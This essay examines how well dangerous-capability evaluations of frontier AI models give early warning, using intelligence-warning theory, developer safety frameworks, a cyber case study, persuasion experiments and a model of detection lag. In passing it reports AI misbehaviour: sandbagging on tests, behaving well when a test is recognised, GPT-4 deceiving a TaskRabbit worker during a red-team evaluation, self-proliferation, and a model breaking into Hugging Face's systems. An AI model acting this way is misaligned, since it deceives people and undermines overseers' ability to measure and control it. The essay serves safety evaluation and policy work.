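# Strategic Warning of Sudden AI Shifts: What Capability Evaluations Can and Cannot Detect

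## What strategic warning is, and what AI capability evaluations measure

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, as do a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests cover a short list of dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Since 2023, Google DeepMind has also described such tests as a form of early warning that reveals a danger while there is still time to prepare for it. Whether the tests can give such warning depends on what warning is, which intelligence services have debated for decades, and on what the tests measure.

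### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a serious new threat is developing, given early enough for people to change their plans but without the exact time or form of the event. Tactical warning is notice of a specific, near event, including who will strike, where, when and how. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's centre for intelligence analysis, explained the difference with the example of a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come. If the neighbourhood has become more attractive to burglars, she can still put up lights, fit better locks and install an alarm.

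For Davis, a warning is meant to limit damage, and accurate prediction is only a means to that end. This separates warning from forecasting. A forecaster who gives a type of event a 5% chance has done well if such events happen about 5% of the time. A warning analyst may have to press a minister to act on the same 5% chance, because the damage would be very large and the minister can still prepare. Whether the event happens also doesn't settle whether the warning was good. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success, although the invasion went ahead. She also repeats an older observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms, because the people who received them had time to avert the threat.

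Surprise also has degrees. People can fail to expect an event at all, or they can expect it and be wrong about the time, place or method. Cynthia Grabo, an American warning analyst, illustrated both in *Strategic Warning*, an article from the early 1970s. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. They correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August, but they had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August. In June 1950 neither American intelligence nor policymakers expected North Korea to attack the South. Nobody had prepared, and analysts mistook the final troop movements they did detect for exercises.

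Grabo thought that analysts have a good chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack. She was less confident that they could judge whether the preparations were complete, less confident still that they could estimate when the preparations would be complete, and least confident that they could predict the date of the attack. Even attackers often did not know the date in advance. Of the 162 operations she cites that had a planned starting day, about 51% began on schedule, 44% began late and 5% began early.

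Not all writers use the terms this way. The American military's dictionary in Grabo's time defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", the idea she was arguing against. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, places a middle stage, operational warning, between the strategic and the tactical. Many people call Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 strategic surprises because the consequences were so great, but an article in Small Wars Journal argues that both were tactical surprises by the CIA's definition. In Davis's account of 2001, which supports this, officials had received and believed a general warning about al-Qaeda but did not take measures to match it. The terms are best used to distinguish kinds of notice, since an enormous event can follow a good strategic warning.

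Warning time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. An alarm helps only if

warning time > time to decide + time to act.

Ikani describes a critical point after which a warning loses its value even if it reaches the right person. The last messages about Pearl Harbor arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action. Grabo similarly argued that political leaders cannot reach new decisions and carry them out in three hours. The time needed depends on the response, so the same warning can be early enough for one recipient and too late for another. A company can postpone a product launch in an afternoon, but a government writing a law or a hospital system replacing its old software may need years.

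### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for such tests, focusing on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It listed nine abilities to look for, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion and political strategy. It also called for alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm.

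Early evaluations tested a range of abilities. In Make-me-say, a game Google DeepMind was developing in 2023, the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word in conversation. ARC Evals, now called METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for self-proliferation, the ability to escape the developer's control, earn money, and use it to rent computers and run further AI systems on them. As part of this work, ARC used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

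A test result leads to action only if someone has decided what should follow from it. A developer can do this by setting a threshold, the level of measured capability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and finds that most of these developers describe such thresholds and compare test results with them.

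Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. It matters because a plain question often fails to show what a model can already do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance considerably.

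For this reason a test gives a lower bound on ability. Write $s(m,e)$ for the score that model $m$ reaches on a task under elicitation method $e$. The model's full ability on the task is the highest score that any method could bring out. A tester tries some method $e_0$, or a handful of them, and gets

$$s(m,e_0) \le \max_e s(m,e).$$

A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget used. A model may even underperform on purpose. Test results can therefore fall well short of what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites 2024 work by METR on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. On some of these tasks, changes in elicitation (the methods used to draw out a model's abilities) made a much larger difference than changes of model version.

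Thorough elicitation is expensive, which is one reason routine tests fall short of it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, contrast it with benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that a computer grades automatically. An agent may fail a benchmark task because it meets a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests, and nobody can step in to help across hundreds of tasks. In their own experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one human intervention, for about $1,000. Development cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run. Benchmarks measure average performance on small budgets, but Kapoor and colleagues think early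 warning requires measuring the best case, because many people may soon be able to do easily what a model can do today under favourable conditions.

However, the lower bound applies only to the tested task, not to real-world harm. For example, a model's good score on exam questions about viruses does not show how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that benchmark scores can be too high, because test questions leak into training data and because models can be trained for any task precise enough to grade automatically.

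*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each result as a lower bound and describe the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the testers tried. The paper concedes that the gap between what testers elicit and what other people might is also the best argument for restricting access to a model. A provider that cannot tell what others will get out of its model has good reason to be careful about who can use it.

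### The tests as an early warning system

Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that testing begin before a large model exists. Developers would examine earlier and weaker models for "early warning signs", then test the new model at intervals during training and again before and after release. Google DeepMind's blog post presenting the paper used a more ambitious term in its title, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*.

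A year later Google DeepMind (2024) turned the idea into company policy. It named thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and promised "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give notice before a model reached one. Version 2.0 of the policy included an "alert threshold" for these tests, the point at which a result raises a flag about a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) still called the tests core to its risk assessment, and in April 2026 the company added further "tracked" levels in certain domains.

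An alert of this kind is as specific as tactical warning in that it identifies one model and one ability but, like strategic warning, it does not indicate who would use the ability, against whom, or when. It also depends on someone having named the ability beforehand.

The blog post says that some risks could "slip through the net" because they depend on social, political and economic forces outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues list other things that evaluations could miss: dangers nobody has thought of, abilities researchers have overlooked, abilities that appear only in larger models, and models that behave well because they recognise a test. They expected users to find new applications after release, so they wanted developers to keep monitoring. They also feared that people would trust the results too much. The claim to examine is therefore more modest than the post's title suggests.

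### Six kinds of technological surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), an essay from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. "Strategic" here refers to the consequences, not the kind of warning. The definition depends on whether decision-makers are surprised. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in published work.

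Langan Riekhof and Lin distinguish six kinds of surprise, in a framework they call provisional. The examples below are theirs, and the last column is an inference from how capability tests work.

| Kind of surprise | Example | Could a test before release detect the equivalent in an AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new science or technology | The discovery of prions in 1982, against the prevailing view that infection required DNA or RNA | In part, if a test happens to exercise the new ability |
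| Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb of August 1949, at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates | Yes, if testers measure the ability regularly |
| Novel application | Hobby quadcopters that soldiers in Ukraine used to direct artillery and drop grenades | Only if the testers think of the application first |
| Diffusion and adoption | Facebook, which grew in a decade from a student network into a global source of news | No |
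| Delayed secondary effects | Asbestos, which had many industrial uses and turned out to cause cancer | Hardly ever |
| Compounding effects | The internet, whose reach depended on personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks | Only for combinations that exist at the time of the test |

Capability tests are best suited to questions of timing. In 1949, American officials knew what an atomic bomb was but lacked a good measurement of Soviet progress toward one. A developer that runs the same cyberattack test on every new model has that kind of measurement for cyberattack capability, at least for its own models.

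The quadcopter is a much harder case. The machine that dropped grenades was the same one that hobbyists had bought for aerial photography. Before it went on sale, testers could have measured its lift, range and camera accurately, but they probably would not have thought of grenades. Diffusion does not even require a new use, because the number of users changes while the product stays the same. Asbestos is slightly different, since a study of its health effects might have revealed the danger early, but a test of what it can do, such as resist fire, would not have. With compounding, testers can give a model the tools that exist today, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that it might later use other, still unreleased models as tools.

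Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that unplanned applications and long-term disruption pose a greater risk than failure to forecast particular advances. If so, tests before release are best at detecting the surprises that matter less. However, Langan Riekhof and Lin rely on selected cases and don't count how often each kind of surprise occurs, and AI may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They call revolutionary breakthroughs rare, but Shevlane and colleagues report that AI developers often fail to foresee their own models' new abilities, which would make surprises of emergence and timing more common in AI than the historical cases suggest.

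Whether capability tests can give strategic warning therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether they reveal a sudden jump in what models can do, inside or outside the domains that developers test, early enough for people to act. The second is whether they can warn of sudden changes in use, which can happen when people find a new application, a new kind of user arrives or use grows very quickly, even if the model's abilities have not changed.

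## Which dangers are tested for, and how the list is made

Capability tests can warn only of dangers that somebody has chosen to test for. Developers record these choices in frontier AI safety frameworks, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that its members' tests typically cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well as the main dangers already named. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

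### From threat to safeguard: cyberattack

Cyberattack is a good domain to follow from beginning to end because in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the highest level the company had defined for that domain.

Choosing which dangers to test for starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm, how, and what stops them today. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's tests and thresholds, warns that a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, and it defines two levels of this danger. A model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds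 of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one person could use a model at this level to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

Testers can't check this by having a model attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy task, a safer exercise whose result should track the real danger. The unsigned article *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes two of the proxies for Astra. One, ExploitBench, is a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI built the other from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 became public between June and August 2026, so they were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

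The next step is elicitation, for which OpenAI says it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available harness, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness can determine the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of software flaw. With a better harness from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

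Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the unsigned article. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score above one means that the model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs the score with other evidence. It can ask for a deeper study, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or an assessment by an outside organisation. Astra's perfect score could not settle whether it had reached the Critical level, because ExploitBench starts from known flaws and that level mainly concerns unknown ones. OpenAI first announced that Astra might be at the Critical level. After gathering more evidence, it concluded in its *Path to Astra* of 1 September that Astra was.

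A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. At the time, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model produces), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI released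 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

### What is on the lists

Most of the lists overlap but are not identical, and one company can keep two. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework*, and in May OpenAI (2026) also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the Code use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

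| Document | Version | Dangers listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Version 2, April 2025 | Tracked, with thresholds: biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement. For research only: long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; autonomous replication; undermining of safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | With levels of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control. Without levels: harmful manipulation |
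| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research and development; sabotage by the model itself |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, as an exploratory category |
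| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

OpenAI's list may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, and Constantin adds that OpenAI thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI still used it to classify Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. No successor to the framework was known to have been published by 1 December 2026, so the April 2025 version appears to still be in force. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level,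 but Astra seems to have reached that level before any update.

The documents differ more in how they deal with dangers that are not on the list. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and it studies its research categories to find ways to measure them. It does not have to test a model for anything else. The original version from December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered unlisted dangers more fully. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, mentions a process for identifying unknown risks. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 made systematic risk identification part of its assessments. The EU Code has the broadest written requirements. A developer that signs it must consider the four named risks for every model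 the Code covers and must also search for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society, but the developer decides how hard to look.

### OpenAI's criteria, and the case for a short list

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
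3. Severe: thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: people could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

There is a good case for being this strict, beginning with severity. A company has limited attention, and a danger that could kill thousands of people deserves more of it than one that could embarrass a customer. OpenAI says it set the bar high for this reason, and that other safety teams and policies deal with lesser harms.

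Expertise is also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to assess a danger, each harder than the last. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. They can test for a bottleneck, a skill experts think a would-be attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique. Or they can simulate much of an attack. In that case they give novices a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. This method gives the best evidence, but it needs domain experts, volunteers, a control group and a lot of time. No company could do it for 50 dangers each time it released a model, and OpenAI was already complaining in 2025 that more frequent releases forced it to rely on tests that scale.

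Measurability matters because a finding that a model is at the Critical level can stop a project worth billions of dollars. If the finding rested on a category as loose as "harm to society", managers would have good reason to dispute it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were right. A short list of well-studied dangers makes it more likely that a bad result leads to action.

The tests may even give developers some evidence of dangers that are not on the list. The Frontier Model Forum points out that general abilities such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, and that general benchmarks can capture jumps that specialised ones miss. If so, a sharp rise in general scores is a reason to look again at everything, although it doesn't show what to look for.

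The criteria can also leave a grave danger untracked because it is hard to test. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers from its tracked categories to its research categories in 2025. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers remain, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. This may well be the right division of labour between a company and a government.

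Two of the criteria also exclude whole kinds of surprise. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path to the harm, so a danger that nobody has yet imagined cannot qualify. The harm must be immediate or irreversible, which excludes slow damage that people could in principle repair, however large it grows. Asbestos might have failed a requirement similar to the first when it went on sale, because nobody knew then how its fibres could lead to cancer.

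### What a short list takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that attempts to show that a model is safe often depend on two premises. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The second is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that serve as early signs, before the dangerous ones appear.

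The first premise is of little use unless the evaluators have covered the threats adequately, and Barnett and Thiergart think they will probably miss some. For misuse, evaluators must find every route an attacker could exploit, while the attacker needs only one. Finding them all may be feasible against amateurs but much less so against a state with its own specialists. AI models also learn differently than people do, and from far more varied material, so they may be strong in areas where human experts would not think to look. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data that notices biological threats people have overlooked.

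If they are right and a serious danger is missing from the list, none of the steps that led to safeguards for Astra takes place. Without a threat model, nobody writes a proxy task, so testers have nothing to elicit, no score to compare with a threshold and no safeguard tied to that threshold. The second premise fails along with the first, because testers choose precursors by working backwards from a danger they have already named. (Whether precursors do appear first for the listed dangers is a separate, empirical question.) Better testing of the listed domains doesn't help, since a developer could raise its chance of detecting a dangerous cyber capability to 100% and still learn nothing about the missing danger. Its safety report would look the same whether the danger was absent or nobody had examined it.

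Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a capability is absent. OpenAI partly agrees. It regards test results as lower bounds, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a new level. The two positions are close if "help to rule out" means that a low score counts alongside other evidence, but they conflict if a developer treats the low score as enough.

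Barnett and Thiergart support their point about elicitation with measurements, such as the jump from 5% to 71%, but their point about unforeseen threats rests on reasoning and hypothetical cases. They do not count how often evaluators have overlooked a serious danger, which would be hard to do. They also agree that evaluations are useful for establishing what a model can do at a minimum, and even for early warning about jobs that AI may automate or ways people might misuse it. Their argument is strong against treating clean results as proof of safety, but much weaker against a developer who claims only that the tests will catch some of the worst dangers and who keeps looking for others.

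### Persuasion: a danger that left the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025, an example of a company choosing to stop tracking a danger that people had foreseen.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It held that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria, since the framework is for severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and it believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI did not address each of its five criteria, but its wording suggests that severity was the main obstacle.

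OpenAI replaced its tracking of persuasion with rules, monitoring and lobbying. It forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates misuse such as covert influence campaigns, and still studies how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It also supports an industry standard for labelling the origin of digital content, and state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. But it is no longer obliged to measure persuasion for each major release or to act when the result crosses a threshold.

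A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, which lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, sets no risk levels for it, and says that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the dangers for which it defines critical levels.

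Meanwhile, researchers outside the companies kept measuring AI persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They released the results in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and have since revised the paper. Five of the eight authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded the study.

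In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI model or a human, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. To make the contest as hard for the AI as they could, the researchers paid bonuses to the best human persuaders, with a top prize of £1,000, and let the debaters choose the proposals.

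| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's advantage, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The proposals 7 days in advance | 5.9 |
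| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place | 4.1 (second experiment only) |

None of the individual humans reliably beat the AI. The debaters matched it only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered little, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

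In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in a follow-up that they had not registered in advance. After five to ten months the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants had a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, the researchers found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

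These results make it hard to defend the removal by arguing that persuasion can't be measured. The experiments produced a repeatable task, a human baseline and an obvious possible threshold, which is whether a model is more persuasive than elite debaters. They were expensive, with 295 human persuaders and almost 19,000 conversations, but a developer could reuse the human results and run only the AI side for each new model.

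The study provides much less evidence about severity, which was probably OpenAI's real objection. A shift of 13 points that shrinks to 2, or a gift of 21 pence, is far less severe than thousands of deaths. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. An effect of 2 points could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough voters, but no one has shown that a campaign can do this. So OpenAI could accept every number in the study and still apply its criteria as it did in 2025. Someone who thinks that slow manipulation of the public is as grave a danger as a cyberattack disagrees with the criteria themselves, above all with the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable.

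The study also lends some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring. If the AI's advantage comes from volume, the harm depends heavily on how many people talk to persuasive systems, how often, and on whose behalf the systems act. A provider can observe some of that only after release, and only on its own services. But to judge how serious a campaign is, an investigator needs to know both how many people it reached and how far a typical conversation moves them, which tests like these measure.

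Outside researchers had been producing such numbers for some time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. One large study from 2025 found that the richness of facts in a model's replies mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or model size. A tester who expected danger mainly from personalised messages or larger models might therefore have designed the wrong test. Outside researchers usually have to wait for a model's release before they can study it. Hackenburg and colleagues held their first conversations in October 2025 and published in June 2026, when the public had been using several of the models for months.

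## How late a threshold test can be

Even when a known danger has its own test and threshold, the alarm may come after a model has already crossed that threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of how this happens, in which much depends on the levels of danger where testers concentrate their effort. How often they test also matters, and one can calculate how much warning a fixed schedule leaves.

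### Danger as a single scale

Bova and colleagues place every AI system on one scale of danger, $y$. Nobody can directly observe a system's true level, $y_t$, which rises as developers improve their systems. Testers have tests aimed at many points on the scale. A test succeeds only if it is aimed at or below the true level, and even then it can miss the danger, for instance because the testers used a poor harness.

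The test sensitivity, $r(y)$, is the rate at which the tests detect danger near level $y$. Testers can expect two detections per unit of the scale the system has covered at a rate of 2, and one detection per ten units at a rate of 0.1. Their estimate of the danger, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test succeeded, so it is a lower bound.

The estimate comes out at or below a given value only if every test between that value and the true level fails. Imagine cutting that stretch into thin slices of width $du$. Each slice has a chance of about $r(u)\,du$ of producing a detection, and therefore a chance of $1 - r(u)\,du$ of producing none. Multiplying the second figure across all the slices gives the probability that the estimate is no higher than $\hat{y}$:

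$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral is the expected number of detections in the stretch. The higher it is, the less likely testers are to detect nothing.

Bova and colleagues use the formula to measure how badly testing can go wrong. The bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level, $E[\hat{y}] - y_t$. The detection lag is how long the tests take to register a level above the threshold $y^*$ once the system has crossed it. The chance of a miss is the probability that they never do, even when danger has reached the top of the scale:

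$$C = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_{\max}} r(u)\,du\right).$$

### Where the tests sit on the scale

In Bova and colleagues' illustrative example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. With a constant rate of 0.5, the chance of a miss is $\exp(-0.5 \times 5) = \exp(-2.5)$, or about 8%. That is a good result for such weak tests, and they attribute it to testing consistently all the way up the scale.

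If the testers run out of money or ideas and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the exponent becomes $0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$, and the chance of a miss rises to $\exp(-0.9)$, about 41%. If the rate is 2 instead of 0.5 in the single level between the threshold and level 6, and still 0.1 above that, the exponent is 2.4 and the chance of a miss is only about 9%.

The table adds two cases in which the testers concentrate on the higher levels. Bova and colleagues report the lags and misses in the first four rows, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

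| Rate below level 6 | Rate above level 6 | Average estimate when true danger is 5 | Chance of an alarm by level 6 | Average lag of the alarms that sound, in time steps | Chance of no alarm by level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 86% | 0.5 | Below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 39% | 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 86% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 39% | 1.3 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.03% |
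| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10% | 2.2 | 12% |

The 8% understates the risk of a late alarm, because an alarm at level 9.9 still counts as a success. With the same constant rate of 0.5, there is a 61% chance that danger rises a full level past the threshold before any alarm sounds. The 61% is probably the more important number for anyone who needs time to respond.

The average lag can also mislead. When the testers with a rate of 0.5 cut back above level 6, their average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.3, although their testing has become much worse. The average covers only the alarms that sounded, and many that would have sounded late now never sound. An institute that judged its tests by their average lag could conclude that they had improved.

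Drops in the rate are easy to find in practice. For example, ExploitBench can't measure any improvement beyond Astra's score of 100%. If a threshold lies in a thinly tested range like this, good tests at lower levels hardly matter. With the threshold at level 8 and a rate of 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss is $\exp(-0.2)$, about 82%, whatever the rate below level 6.

Putting all testing effort into the most severe dangers delays the warning, as the last two rows show. The tests will probably detect the crossing eventually, but when true danger is already at 5, the average estimate is about 1. Testers could fix the delay by starting their strong tests exactly at the threshold, but the prompt alarm would then be the first sign of any danger, because no test would have registered the rise from 2 to 3 to 4. Nobody would have had a reason to prepare safeguards or write policy in the meantime.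 Bova and colleagues add that a long run of results that show no danger can tempt people to cut the testing budget or speed up development.

Testing only near the current estimate fails in another way. Testers use past estimates, which are too low, to decide where to aim the next tests, so the errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a race between developers in which early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and the dangers seem well understood. Investment in new tests then falls, the systems outgrow the old tests, and the bias grows quickly.

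### A domain that nobody tests

Bova and colleagues do not apply their model to a domain without tests, so the following extension of it is not one of their results.

Let $y$ be danger in a tested domain such as cyberattack, and $z$ danger in a domain that no one tests. The rate for $z$ is zero at every level, so the integral is zero and the chance of missing a crossing is $\exp(0) = 1$. Raising the cyberattack rate from 0.5 to 2 sharply reduces the chance of a miss for $y$ but doesn't change it for $z$.

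Better cyberattack tests help with $z$ only if the two abilities rise together. If $z$ always equalled $y$, testers could use one estimate for both. If $z$ depended on something else, such as a new kind of training data, the cyberattack result would not help predict it. Between these extremes, an estimate of $z$ inferred from $y$ has the full lag of the cyberattack tests, plus any error in the link between the two. The Frontier Model Forum reports a correlation between general and specialised abilities, which gives some reason to hope for a useful link.

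### How a testing schedule uses up warning time

In the model, lag is a matter of weak tests. A perfect test can be late as well if testers run it too seldom.

Consider an invented developer that sets its alert one doubling below the level it considers dangerous. Its models' ability doubles every four months, and it tests them every three months. The buffer is therefore worth four months. But a model may pass the alert level the day after a test, and then nobody finds out for three months. In general, if $b$ is the buffer in doublings, $D$ the doubling time and $T$ the interval between tests,

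$$\text{shortest warning time} = bD - T = 1 \times 4 - 3 = 1 \text{ month}.$$

The longest time is four months, and the average is two and a half months. Two weeks spent running the tests and discussing the results would halve the shortest time.

Bias delays the alert further. If weak elicitation makes the model look half a doubling less capable than it is, the alert comes two months later than it otherwise would, and in the worst case capability reaches the dangerous level a month before the alert.

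Faster progress has a similar effect. If the doubling time falls to two months, the model crosses the same buffer in two months, which is less than the interval between tests. In one case out of three, the model reaches the dangerous level before anyone learns that it passed the alert level. The developer can restore its month of warning by testing every month or by widening the buffer to two doublings, although a wider buffer produces more alerts that turn out not to matter.

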